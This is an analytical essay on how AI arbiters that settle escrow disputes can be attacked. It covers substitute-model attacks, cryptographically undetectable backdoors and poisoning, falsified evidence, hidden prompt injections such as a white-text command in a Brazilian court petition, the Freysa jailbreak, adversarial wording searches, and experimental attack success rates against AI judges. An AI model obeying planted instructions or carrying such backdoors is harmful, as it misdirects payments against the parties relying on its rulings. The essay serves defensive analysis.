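| Trusted hardware | The expected software ran on a genuine chip | The manufacturer, the isolation and physical security | Seven cents a query in the simulations of *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, with challenges and spot-checks | Ideally nobody outside the isolated area, except the model's owner |
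| Re-execution | Providers agreed, or a referee found the faulty step | One honest provider and enough time to challenge | One full run for each provider | Every provider |

### Why a correct run can still give a false verdict

Write *w* for the hidden weights, *c* for the public commitment and *y* for the ruling. A zero-knowledge proof establishes that some *w* matches *c* and that

*M*_w(*s*, *e*) = *y*.

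Like Gensyn's receipts, the equation does not show whether the evidence is true. It still holds when the developer has crafted *e* to mislead the model. In that case, the operator runs the promised model honestly and produces a valid proof, and a contract that requires one pays the developer. Trusted hardware and re-execution would confirm the same ruling.

The equation also does not show that *w* is a competent judge. Gong and Liu (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe a provider who keeps the advertised architecture and number of parameters but chooses weights that make most of the computation collapse, and so does the work of a much smaller model while still producing valid proofs. Their provider wants to save money, but an operator who wanted to favour certain parties could presumably also commit to weights that do so. The commitment stops the operator from switching models between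 disputes, but it does not show that the first model was fair.

Auditors can test a model without seeing it. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, runs safety tests inside trusted hardware, so the provider can keep its model secret and the auditor its questions. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose. For a 512-token test, proving the operations the system covers takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with one to two billion parameters, and about 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Such tests should expose an arbiter that cannot read a specification, but they are weaker evidence of how an arbiter would handle a submission that someone has spent weeks designing to mislead it.

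### Attacking a model without its weights

An attacker can train a substitute for a hidden model. He sends the arbiter a range of specifications and submissions, records its rulings and trains a local model to give the same answers. Because he has the substitute's weights, he can search for a submission that misleads it, then send that submission to the real arbiter. The attack depends on transfer, meaning that a submission that misleads the substitute also misleads the arbiter. Buterin considered this a major objection to hidden models, and noted that an attacker might need little more than the training data.

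Blockchain arbitration could make substitutes easier to build. If the agreements, evidence and rulings are public, an attacker can use every settled dispute as a training example. The hidden model may also be a modified version of a well-known open model, which would give the attacker a good substitute before he sends any queries.

Buterin proposes strict limits on who may query the model and how often. But the client and the developer have good reason to test an arbiter before they lock up 100,000 dollars. They may want to know how it interprets "professional and in keeping with the brand", and any test that shows them this would also be useful to an attacker.

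More test submissions help both an honest party checking the model and an attacker trying to mislead it. If an honest party submits *n* test cases and sees no wrong rulings, they can be 95% confident that the error rate on such cases is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). If each of an attacker's *n* trial submissions has a 1% chance of misleading the model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

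| Queries allowed | Error rate that an honest tester can rule out | Chance that the attacker finds a working submission |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 45% | 5% |
| 50 | above 6% | 39% |
| 300 | above 1% | 95% |

An honest party therefore learns almost nothing under a limit of five queries, while a limit of 300 gives the attacker most of what he needs. The calculation treats the attacker's attempts as independent, but in practice he would learn from each answer and probably need fewer. Unless the operator checks identities, he could also get 300 queries by opening 60 accounts with five each.

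Charging for queries has a similar drawback. At 20 dollars each, 300 queries cost 6,000 dollars, which more than doubles the 5,000 dollars of preparation assumed earlier. No honest party to a 500-dollar dispute would pay that. An independent auditor could run the 300 tests once and publish only the error rate, so the parties would need few queries of their own. But they would have to trust the auditor, and they still wouldn't know how the model reads an unusual clause in their own contract.

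### Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

Hiding a model also protects anyone who corrupted it during training. In a poisoning attack, someone adds training data that teaches the model to behave harmfully. The result may be a backdoor, which leaves the model's behaviour normal until an input contains a particular trigger. A backdoored arbiter might judge websites sensibly for months but approve any submission that includes a certain pattern of words. Ordinary tests would miss the backdoor because the testers would not know the pattern.

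*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, testing cannot be relied on to find a backdoor. The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In outline, a malicious trainer can alter any model so that it gives the same answers as the original unless the input contains a valid signature, in which case it gives the answer the key's holder wants. Someone without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, so no practical number of queries will expose the change.

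That result covers people who can only send queries. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger one for certain learning algorithms based on random features, where the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Nobody has proved this for the large language models that would serve as arbiters. Still, the result shows that certifying a "reasonable training process" would require checking that nobody chose the random numbers, as well as checking the data and the algorithm.

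Attackers who can only supply poisoned examples are in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If a training procedure can teach the model to recognise the trigger from a given number of labelled examples, a defender with as many can use the same procedure to recognise it too. So a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was simple, and neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

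This argument assumes that the defender has the model's weights and a representative set of triggering inputs. If the arbiter is secret, outsiders have no weights to inspect, and their first examples of the trigger may be false verdicts on which contracts have already paid out. Secrecy makes flaws harder for outsiders to find, which helps an insider who has planted one. Publishing the model gives defenders a chance of finding the kind of backdoor Kaneko studied, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

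### Publishing the model later

Buterin suggested a compromise for systems that rank social media posts. The company would publish a proof tying each ranking to the hash of a model, then release the model perhaps a year later. People could then confirm that it was the right model and test it for bias. By then the company would be using a newer model, so attacks on the old one would be less useful.

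An AI arbiter could also publish its old model's weights after replacing it, provided that no open contract still depended on that model. This would discourage an operator who cares about his reputation from using a crudely biased model. But a false verdict does much more lasting damage than a wrong ranking, and a client who learns a year later that the arbiter was biased still has to recover the money. If the operator had only updated the model slightly, attackers could also use the old weights as a good substitute for the new ones. A company that replaced its model completely each year would avoid that problem, but it would have to establish each time that the new model was a competent judge.

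### Buterin's combined defence

Buterin thought no single measure would protect an AI that applies a system's rules, but he hoped that three together might make attacks difficult enough: hiding the model, allowing very few queries and requiring proof of where each query came from. His example was Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to confirm that they are distinct human beings. Its models accept only images digitally signed by the company's own camera, so an attacker cannot simply upload thousands of altered pictures. He acknowledged that this might still fail, because people can wear patches or jewellery designed to mislead the model through a genuine camera.

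The website escrow has no equivalent of the camera. A signed recording could show that the screenshots came from a particular address at a particular time, which would stop the developer from submitting pictures of a different site. But the developer built the site, so he can put misleading material on the real pages, and the recording will include it.

Buterin proposed that a DAO should decide who may contribute training data and who may query the finished model. Its members would use multi-party computation, which lets several people compute a result together without showing one another their data. They could train and run the arbiter without any of them seeing the weights.

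He called the plan extremely ambitious and gave three reasons why it might fail. The cryptography might add too much overhead to compete with a company that simply asks for trust. The proof timings from 2025 and 2026 leave this open, since none of them covers training a model in encrypted form. There might also be no good way to let many people contribute data while keeping out poisoned data. Finally, the participants in the multi-party computation might collude, as the operators of bridges between blockchains have done. In an arbitration system, colluding members could reconstruct the hidden weights and rehearse attacks in private while everyone else still believed the model was secret.

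## Ways to make an AI arbiter rule wrongly

An attacker can falsify what the model reads, so that it orders the wrong payment even if it reads every word correctly. An attacker can also leave the facts alone and influence how the model interprets them, or word the agreement to influence a later ruling. In the table, the attacker is the developer in the website escrow, but a client who wanted a refund for good work could use the same methods.

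| Route | What the developer does | Stage that fails | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying the source | Sets up his server to show the arbiter a working checkout that other visitors don't get | Evidence | The client, by trying the checkout himself |
| Placing instructions inside evidence | Hides a command to the model in a page or report | Prompt | Anyone who inspects the raw text that the model received |
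| Searching for wording or images | Tries many versions of his submission on a copy of the model and sends one that it approves | Model output | Perhaps nobody from the submission alone, though the client can see that the ruling is wrong |
| Arguing misleadingly in plain view | Describes a fault as a design choice | Model output | The client, if he may reply |
| Drafting the agreement | Proposes a clause that people and the model read differently | Agreement | The client, before he locks up the money |

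### Falsifying the source

In November 2025, an edit to an online map of the war in Ukraine decided a Polymarket contract. The contract was a bet on whether Russia would capture a particular road intersection in the town of Myrnohrad by the end of 15 November. The rules, which Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15* reproduces, used a map by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, to settle the bet. If any part of the intersection was red on the map by the deadline, the answer was "yes", even if Russia later lost the intersection.

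According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), someone made an unauthorised edit to the map on the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time, and the edit was gone before normal work began the next morning. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025) reports that the contract paid out as "yes" because of the edit. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* puts the highest return at 33,000%, which means the share was bought for about 0.3 cents.

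It is less certain who made the edit and why. The institute removed a geospatial researcher's name from its website on 18 November, and one unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him. The institute did not confirm this, and none of these reports identifies a bet he placed. The timing is also unclear. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* dates the false advance to just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November. That was early morning in Washington, well before the night when the institute says the edit was made. Press reports put the trading at $1.3 million, while Struct shows $289,000 for this contract. The larger figure may include similar contracts with other deadlines.

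A model could have read the map and the rules correctly and still answered "yes". The rules excluded "temporary glitches or errors", but a red patch looks the same whether or not an analyst has approved it. Even the correction would not have settled the matter, because a patch that stops being red could mean that Ukraine had retaken the intersection, and later losses did not count under the rules. To rule correctly, the arbiter needed to know what had happened inside the institute.

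The institute now marks its map while staff are editing it and posts a second note when the day's changes are final. An arbiter that waited for the second note would probably have avoided this error, but it could still rule wrongly if a false edit survived review. a16z crypto recommends relying on several independent sources. The contract named a second map, DeepStateMap, but only in case the first was unavailable. If both maps had to agree, an attacker would have to alter both, but genuine differences between them would leave some contracts undecided.

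Bettors may also pressure the people who publish the facts. Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, describes death threats from people who wanted him to change his report of a missile strike on Israel. At least one bettor offered him a share of the profits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but he did not change the report and went to the police. Știrile ProTV's *„Abominabil*, relaying Guardian reporting, describes a trader who disliked the war map and decided to phone the institute about it.

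An attacker may not need to involve the publisher. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the French weather agency filed a complaint about suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. Temperature spikes on 6 and 15 April 2026 coincided with large wins for a few new Polymarket accounts, according to DL News. The complaint does not establish who touched the sensor.

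The developer in the website escrow runs the source himself, so he can deceive the arbiter without an insider or a threat. His server can recognise the arbiter's visit and return a page on which every purchase succeeds. The client will find the fault as soon as he tries to buy something, but he then has to convince the arbiter that it saw a different site. A neutral service that loaded the site at unannounced times from ordinary home connections would make this deception harder.

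### Placing instructions inside evidence

A prompt injection places instructions inside material the model should only assess. The model may obey them because they arrive in the same text as the operator's instructions. The planted instructions can be invisible to people. Software that feeds a PDF to a model usually extracts the characters stored in the file and ignores their colour, so the model receives white text on a white page that a human reader would miss. Tiny type, text outside the visible page and invisible characters have a similar effect.

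On 12 May 2026, the 3rd Labour Court of Parauapebas, in Brazil, fined a claimant's lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, or about 84,250 reais, for hiding a command in white type in their opening petition (case 0001062-55.2025.5.08.0130). The court also notified the bar association. *Quando a petição vira armadilha* (Sagin, 2026) gives a detailed account of the ruling.

The command told any AI that read the petition to contest it only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Contesting a petition is the defendant's job, so the most likely target was an AI tool drafting the defence. The defendant never filed a defence, and the command had no effect. A developer could similarly use hidden text to target the AI assistant that the client uses to write his objection. The arbiter would then receive a weak objection and could rule wrongly without reading the hidden text.

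Accounts differ on how the court found the hidden command. Ben Ammar and Shearman (2026), in *Prompt Injection*, and Marques, in *Prompt injection*, credit Galileu, an AI system that helps Brazilian labour courts draft rulings. Sagin writes that the court noticed irregularities in the document and revealed the text by changing its colour. If Galileu found it, at least one court tool can detect a crude injection. A person can detect one by copying the whole page into a plain text editor.

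The court held that the Brazilian lawyers committed the offence when they filed the petition, whether or not it misled anyone. An escrow bond gives weaker protection, because the developer loses it only if his attack fails. A fine for the attempt can also punish a developer whose attack succeeded, but only if the court can identify him. The lawyers had signed the petition and held licences that a disciplinary body could review, whereas a pseudonymous developer may have neither a known name nor a licence.

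Brazilian authorities have since treated this as a general problem. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026) proposes measures for preventing, detecting and auditing hidden commands in court AI. A notice from TJAC (2026), the state court of Acre, distinguishes deliberate injection from careless use of AI and treats the most serious cases as possible procedural fraud. Brazilian rules also require a judge to review an AI tool's output, so an injection has to get past the judge as well as the tool, whereas an AI arbiter's ruling leads to payment without any such review.

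### The Freysa game

In November 2024, players paid to send messages to Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a prize fund of real money and had one overriding rule never to release it. Anyone could play, and whoever got Freysa to release the money won it.

Bitcoinist dates the launch to 22 November. According to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the game's published code, the fund started at $3,000 and the first message cost $10. The fee rose by 0.78% with each message, up to a cap of $4,500. The fund received 70% of each fee, and the developers kept the rest. The model's instructions were public, so players could test messages on other models before paying.

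The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reported the win on 29 November, after 195 players had made 482 attempts. Its *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* gives the prize as 47,316.05 dollars and the final fee as 449.22. With that prize and fee, a message was worth sending if its chance of success was above about 0.95%. Only one of the 482 messages succeeded, or 0.2%, but that average is a poor guide to a skilled player's chances.

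The winning message misled the model about what its own payment function did. According to The Decoder, the player posed as an administrator and described the function that released the prize as the one for accepting incoming money. He then offered a $100 contribution. The model called the function to accept it, which released the whole fund. The rule against sending money did not prevent this because the model had classified the transaction as an incoming payment.

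An arbiter might make a similar mistake if a developer's report persuaded it that "release" only recorded that the files had arrived. Freysa otherwise differs from arbitration, because the model had no agreement to interpret, facts to establish or opposing party to hear, and players could keep trying as long as they paid. In arbitration, a developer may get only one submission, and the client may be able to answer it. But an arbiter has to release the money in many honest cases, so a wrong release attracts less attention than it did in Freysa, where every release was wrong.

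Freysa, the Brazilian filing and the map edit were not attacks on a live AI arbiter, so they do not show whether anyone has yet taken money from one by deceiving it.

### Searching for wording or images that the model misjudges

If small changes in presentation affect the ruling, an attacker can try to manipulate it without inserting commands or making false statements. He can use an adversarial input, which is material crafted to make a model misjudge it. For example, a developer whose website is under review could rewrite his cover note, reorder the screenshots or adjust their contrast, test each version on a copy of the model, and submit one that the copy approves. None of this changes the website itself, whereas tuning the work to a known scoring guide would.

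Such a search helps a developer more the closer his site is to deserving approval. Suppose the model scores submissions from 0 to 100 and approves those at 60 or above. The site deserves a 40, but changes in wording move its score around that average with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 2.3% of versions pass, so the developer needs about 44 attempts on average, which cost roughly $9 at 20 cents each. If the site deserves a 30, only 0.13% pass, and he needs about 740 attempts, which cost roughly $150.

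Random rewording therefore takes little effort even for poor work, but a nearly adequate site needs far fewer trials, and outsiders find it harder to recognise a false verdict on it.

The client may find nothing suspicious in the submission. An operator could reword it, compress the screenshots and ask the model again. If the ruling changes, it probably depended on the presentation. This test costs a few cents, but it will also flag honest submissions in close disputes. The operator then has to decide what the contract should do when one run returns "release" and the next returns "refund".

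### Arguing misleadingly in plain view

A developer can also mislead the arbiter with an argument that everyone can read. Suppose he makes 50 test purchases and 47 succeed. The other three, all with cards from one large bank, fail because of an error in the site's code. He could report the tests in either of two ways:

- "Of 50 test purchases, 47 succeeded. Three failed because the site cannot process cards from one bank."
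- "All 47 purchases with supported cards succeeded. The site declined three attempts with unsupported cards, as expected."

The numbers are the same in both versions, but the word "unsupported" in the second makes a fault look like a decision about which cards to accept. A model that adopts this description may conclude that the checkout works.

Schefold (2026), in *The Deception Delta*, found a comparable error when AI models examined smart contracts. He gave 22 models only the compiled code of 13 contracts written for the test. Most of the contracts contained a mechanism that let a privileged party take the deposits. The models detected the mechanism in 41% of runs when nothing disguised it and in 21% when the contract was designed to mislead them. In some runs a model described the mechanism correctly but then accepted the contract's own account of it as harmless bookkeeping, which Schefold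 calls rationalisation.

Compiled code is much harder to read than a test report, so Schefold's percentages do not carry over to arbitration. His contrast with a study by Thornton is more useful. In that study, misleading comments in readable source code hardly changed how often models found flaws, which Schefold attributes to the models' ability to check comments against the program. On this account, the word "unsupported" could mislead an arbiter that has only the developer's report, but an arbiter that can read the error log or make a purchase could test it.

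The client can challenge the misleading version by replying that the bank serves a third of his customers and that nobody agreed to exclude it. An arbiter that hears only the developer lacks this protection.

### Where advocacy becomes manipulation

Whether the second report is manipulation depends partly on the agreement. If the specification lists that bank's cards, "unsupported" is false. If it requires only "a working checkout", the developer is arguing for a narrow reading, as any advocate might. Ben Ammar and Shearman note that solicitors in England and Wales may make only "properly arguable" statements. That standard would rule out the report in the first case and might allow it in the second, though a candid developer would still mention the coding error.

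The Brazilian ruling offers a clearer boundary for hidden text. In Sagin's account, the court reasoned that a lawyer who acts as an agent of sabotage loses the protection the law gives advocacy. One sign of sabotage is that the author needs the other side not to see the text. That is true of white type but not of the report about unsupported cards, which the developer expects the client to read and hopes will win the argument anyway.

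A ban on all instructions to the model would also block ordinary arguments, because they contain instructions. "The arbiter should find that the checkout meets clause 3" is a request for a particular ruling, and a party who could not write it could hardly argue at all. A filter would instead have the harder job of separating a request supported by reasons from a command to ignore the rules. The message that won Freysa fell between the two, since much of it was a false explanation of how the system worked.

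Wording found by repeated testing is even harder to regulate. Suppose the developer added "as expected" because 200 private trials showed that the phrase raised his chance of approval. Another developer might have written the same sentence without testing anything. The arbiter receives identical text from both, so no rule about the text can permit one and forbid the other. Human advocates also choose their words to suit a particular judge, so the reasonable objection is only that the phrase gives the arbiter no further reason to think the checkout works. The sensible remedy is to make the arbiter less sensitive to the phrase, since punishing its use would also penalize the developer who tested nothing.

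An operator can therefore forbid hidden content and false statements with some hope of enforcing the ban. Against other kinds of manipulation, the operator relies on the client's right to reply and on giving the arbiter some way to check what the parties say.

### Drafting the agreement for a later misreading

The developer's best opportunity to manipulate the arbiter may come before any work begins. Suppose the agreement says that faults reported more than five days after delivery do not count, while an annex makes an exception for faults that prevent purchases. The developer tests several placements and wordings of the exception on the arbiter's model and keeps one that the model tends to overlook. The client reads the annex and believes he is protected. When he reports a broken checkout on the sixth day, the model applies the five-day limit and releases the money.

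The verdict is false because the agreement supports a refund. Without the exception, the same ruling would be correct, and the client would simply have made a bad bargain. The attack depends on wording that people and the model read differently, and the developer has months to look for it.

Schefold's hardest contracts hid the harm in a similar way. Some reached the harmful step through a chain of functions that each looked harmless, and on the hardest designs the models detected it in only 2–4% of runs. Models read ordinary prose far better than compiled code, so this result suggests testing for the same weakness in long agreements but doesn't show how large it would be there.

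A client can protect himself by testing the arbiter on hypothetical cases before he locks up the money, including a serious fault reported on the sixth day. But he has to think of the right case, which the developer already knows. Intent will be difficult to prove afterwards, because honest authors also write terms that models misapply, as Gensyn found with vague prompts. The Myrnohrad rules made a small edit decisive because any red on the intersection was enough, and there is no sign that their author planned this. Courts often interpret an ambiguous clause against the party who wrote it. An operator could instruct an arbiter to do the same, but this would help only if the model detected the ambiguity.

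In a DAO, the corresponding risk comes from whoever drafts the constitution or proposes an amendment. Members may approve a harmless-looking clause without testing how the model interprets it, and its author can wait until the treasury is large before exploiting the model's misreading.

### Restricting what the parties may submit

GenLayer's *Prompt Injection*, a page of advice for developers, recommends taking as little input from users as possible and writing most of the prompt into the contract's code. It warns against free-form input, which users can manipulate. It also recommends strict limits on the model's output, simple contract logic and human review of critical decisions.

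Limiting the model's output prevents some thefts. If the model may return only "release" or "refund", nobody can persuade it to name a new recipient or a larger sum. But an attacker can still persuade it to return the wrong one of those two words. Freysa's model also lost the fund through a function it was allowed to call.

The arbiter's input could be limited by replacing the developer's report with a form. He might enter the site's address, the delivery date and a yes or no for each clause, which leaves little room for a command or a misleading description. But the address leads to a whole website that he wrote, which could contain either. Software could instead test the site and pass only the results to the model. That would work for the clauses on loading time and perhaps the checkout, but those are the clauses where the parties least need an AI arbiter.

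Restricting evidence to a form makes it harder to judge disputes that depend on context. In the dispute over "support for returning customers", for example, the best evidence may be a message in which the client described what he wanted. A form with no place for messages keeps out injections, but it also keeps out that evidence. The design clause has the same problem, because a developer cannot explain with a yes or no why his layout suits the brand.

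Suppose 20 of every 100 disputes depend on such context, and the model decides 90% of them correctly with the messages but only 50% without them. The restriction then causes eight more wrong rulings, so it reduces total errors only if it prevents more than eight wrong rulings caused by attacks. An operator who rarely sees attacks would do better to keep the free text, while one whose contracts hold large sums might accept the extra mistakes.

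Some protections burden honest parties less. Sagin recommends telling the model to treat a document only as material for analysis and to ignore any commands in it, which he considers simple but effective. Schefold tested similar warnings on his contracts and found no overall benefit, with some models doing better and others worse. Converting each document into an image before the model reads it removes text that people cannot see and leaves honest evidence mostly intact. The operator can also show each party the exact text that the model will receive from the other. Neither conversion nor disclosure stops a misleading argument in plain view, but disclosure lets the client answer it.

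## How often attacks on AI judges succeed in experiments

Developers were using AI models to grade essays, code and other models' answers well before anyone connected one to an escrow, and security researchers have attacked these graders in controlled tests. Published success rates range from under 1% to nearly 100%, partly because of real differences between models and partly because of how each team designed its test.

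### How researchers test a judge

Researchers collect cases with known answers and record how the judge rules on them. They then add attack material to the same cases and count how many rulings change. Depending on the experiment, the judge scores a submission, chooses the better of two, or passes or fails one by comparing it with a reference answer. The website arbiter also passes or fails a submission, but it has no reference answer.

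Some attackers in these tests have the model's weights, some see the probabilities behind each answer, and some see only the answer. Some submit a single text written in advance, while others revise theirs thousands of times. A low success rate for a single prepared text is therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker who keeps revising would succeed.

Success rates also depend on how a study defines success. Some studies count an attack as successful if it raises a score from 3 to 5 out of 10, but that would not release money from a contract that requires a 6. Researchers may also use another model to decide whether each attack worked. *PISmith* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to attack defences against prompt injection, relies on GPT-4o-mini for this. Two people checked 200 of the model's decisions and agreed with 196.

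A judge sometimes gives the answer an attacker wants without any attack. *LongPIBench* (2026), a set of prompt injection tests on long documents, measures how often this happens. In its paper-review task, the attacker's preferred outcome appeared in 3% of cases without an injection and in all cases with one, so the attack accounts for nearly the whole result. If the rate without an injection had been 90%, the attack would have added only ten percentage points.

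AI judges can have a substantial error rate on contested questions even without an attack. Wen and colleagues asked five models each of 259 disputed Polymarket questions three times. Depending on the model, the majority answer differed from UMA's final result in 10% to 29% of cases. Some of these differences may be mistakes by UMA's voters.

### Commands inside the submission

In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) attacked three open models from Google and Meta and two commercial models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They drew 50 cases from each of four tasks, including code review and predicting which answer people would prefer. A plain command to award a top score succeeded in 57.5% to 66.7% of cases against the open models and in about 30% against the commercial ones. An automated search, which kept rewriting the attack in response to the judge's output,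 succeeded in 73.8% of cases against the most vulnerable open model, 45.7% against GPT-4 and 42.9% against Claude 3 Opus.

These figures overstate the danger to an escrow. Maloyan and Namiot counted an attack as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the verdict. For the smallest Gemma model, the automated search succeeded by that measure in 73.8% of cases but changed the verdict in only 35.6%. The margins of error also look too small. A success rate near 30% in 200 cases has a margin of about six points either way, but the study reports only three.

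The comparisons within the study are more useful. The automated search worked in 68.7% of cases where the judge had to predict human preferences, compared with 51.8% in code review. In the website escrow, the clause about a "professional" design may therefore be easier to attack than the one about a working checkout. Attacks that worked on one open model also worked on another in 50.5% to 62.6% of attempts, but in only 22.4% to 35.2% when the target was GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. A developer who practises on a free model would therefore succeed much less often if the arbiter used a stronger commercial one.

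Shi and colleagues published an earlier method of optimisation-based injection, JudgeDeceiver, in 2024. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports success rates of 89% to 99% for this type of attack.

The best recent models resist simple commands far better. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) gave judges pairs of answers in which the worse one carried a note addressed to the evaluator, and counted how many previously correct verdicts the note reversed. He tested general-purpose models and 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing text and are much cheaper to run.

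| Judge | Accuracy without an attack on JudgeBench, one of the two test sets | Correct verdicts that the note reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 2.3% |
| DReX-Max (decision model) | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Mercury-Decide (decision model) | 79.7% | 49.0% |
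| Qwen3.5-4B (small open model), without reasoning | 65.6% | 77.3% |

An AI judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it resists manipulation. Mercury-Decide was more accurate than Haiku, but the note reversed Mercury-Decide's correct verdicts at about twenty times the rate of Haiku's. An operator who chose an arbiter by accuracy and price could easily pick a vulnerable one.

Without any attack, Opus 5.5 chose the wrong answer in 5.3% of the JudgeBench pairs, so ordinary mistakes were much more common than successful injections. But the test used a prepared note that nobody revised to suit a particular model. The two test sets contain only 769 pairs in total, so the 0.4% comes from a handful of cases. The judges were also comparing two answers, and Maloyan and Namiot found such judges harder to manipulate than judges scoring one answer alone. The website arbiter has only one site to assess.

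Subramanian's results also suggest that a long, polished report on a broken checkout, which no rule against injection would forbid, might help the developer more than a hidden instruction. On another test set, GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 points of accuracy when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, and most of the decision models lost between 15 and 33 points.

### Passes that the answer did not earn

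*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run that revealed a weakness in the AI judge. The model was supposed to learn to solve problems, but it began replying with only a stock opening phrase, and the judge kept marking those replies correct.

The researchers then gave a range of judges ten empty replies, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and phrases that announce a solution without giving one. Each judge had both the question and the correct answer. On a test set covering many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted the empty replies as correct 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 both averaged under 1%, though o1 accepted one of the phrases in 10.8% of cases on a second test set. Asking the judge to reason step by step did not reliably reduce these errors.

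The client would notice if the developer delivered a blank page, but the result still matters for arbitration because it shows that a judge can approve a submission for reasons unrelated to its content, even when it has the right answer to compare it with.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) automated the search for such replies. The program finds the words the judge model rates most likely at the start of an answer, builds strings of up to seven tokens from them, and keeps those that turn the judge's "no" into a "yes". Because the strings consist of likely words, many look like ordinary text. One everyday word of acknowledgement made Qwen3-30B accept between 50% and 87% of wrong answers, depending on the test set.

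In 22 of 24 combinations of model and test set, at least one string in the pool worked on more than 90% of the questions. However, the pools were large (936 strings for Llama 3.3 70B on a set of mathematics problems), and the median success rate for a single string across the tests was 30.3%.

These strings replaced the entire answer. Adding a string to a wrong solution instead succeeded 58.1% of the time against Omni-Judge, a model built for grading, 27.5% against Llama 3.2 3B and at most 23% against the Qwen and Gemma models. This version is closer to the website escrow, where the developer delivers a real but faulty shop and chooses the words that accompany it.

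### False documents in legal questions

An arbiter may also reason well from a false document. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how EU laws affect one another, such as whether one act repeals or extends another. They asked the questions without documents, then with the genuine texts, and then with texts they altered to point towards a wrong answer.

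GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 62.6% of questions correctly from memory and 92.5% with the genuine texts. With the altered texts it scored 13.4%, even though its prompt allowed it to disregard material that seemed misleading. Random guessing among four options would have scored 25%, so the alterations steered the model towards particular wrong answers. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gained less from the genuine texts, scoring 68.0%, but the altered texts also hurt it less, and it scored 31.8% with them.

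GPT-OSS 20B scored 88.4% with genuine texts but only 35.7% when the researchers altered a fifth of the material. An AI model wrote both the questions and the alterations, so the test may not resemble what a human forger would produce. The test was also severe because the altered passages all agreed with one another.

A developer cannot rewrite an agreement that both parties have already fixed, but he may be able to falsify a test log or a bank notice. The arbiter will have less background knowledge to check these against than GPT-OSS had for published EU law. If the arbiter fetched the original notice directly from the bank, the developer would have to falsify it at the bank.

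### How far the results apply to a dispute

The published success rates are probably too low for valuable contracts, because none of these experiments put an escrow's money at stake. A developer who stands to gain 100,000 dollars has reason to keep trying until an attack works, while a researcher can stop once he has enough results for a paper. The developer can also deliver a nearly adequate site, which should be easier to pass off as acceptable than the many plainly wrong answers in the test sets.

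The lack of an opposing party probably has the opposite effect, because nobody in these tests replies to the attacker's submission. In the escrow, the client could tell the arbiter that the checkout rejected his card and attach a recording of the failure. That reply might defeat an attack that would have worked unopposed, but these experiments do not measure how often. The client could also attack the arbiter, and the ruling might then depend on whose attack was stronger.

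The tests also end with the judge's first answer, with no appeal that could correct it, and they mostly use questions with settled answers. The clause "professional and in keeping with the brand" has no settled answer, so a researcher could measure whether an attack changed the ruling on it but would struggle to show that the new ruling was false. For these reasons, a published success rate cannot simply replace *p*, the attacker's chance of success, in the earlier calculations. It is better evidence about which models and defences are weaker than others.

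### The main defences

The simplest defence separates the operator's instructions from the material the model must assess. Spotlighting puts special markers around one of the two, and prompt sandwiching repeats the instructions after the untrusted text so that the model reads them last. StruQ trains the model to treat the two as separate channels. Even then, the model has to read the evidence closely to judge it, so the evidence can still influence it.

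The wording of the instructions also has a large effect. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changing the template alone moved robustness by up to 40 percentage points in a comparison of 12 models. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) also found large differences between templates that were all clear and well structured. But when Schefold tried six kinds of prompt on contracts that hid a theft in their structure, the detection rate varied by only 3.5 points.

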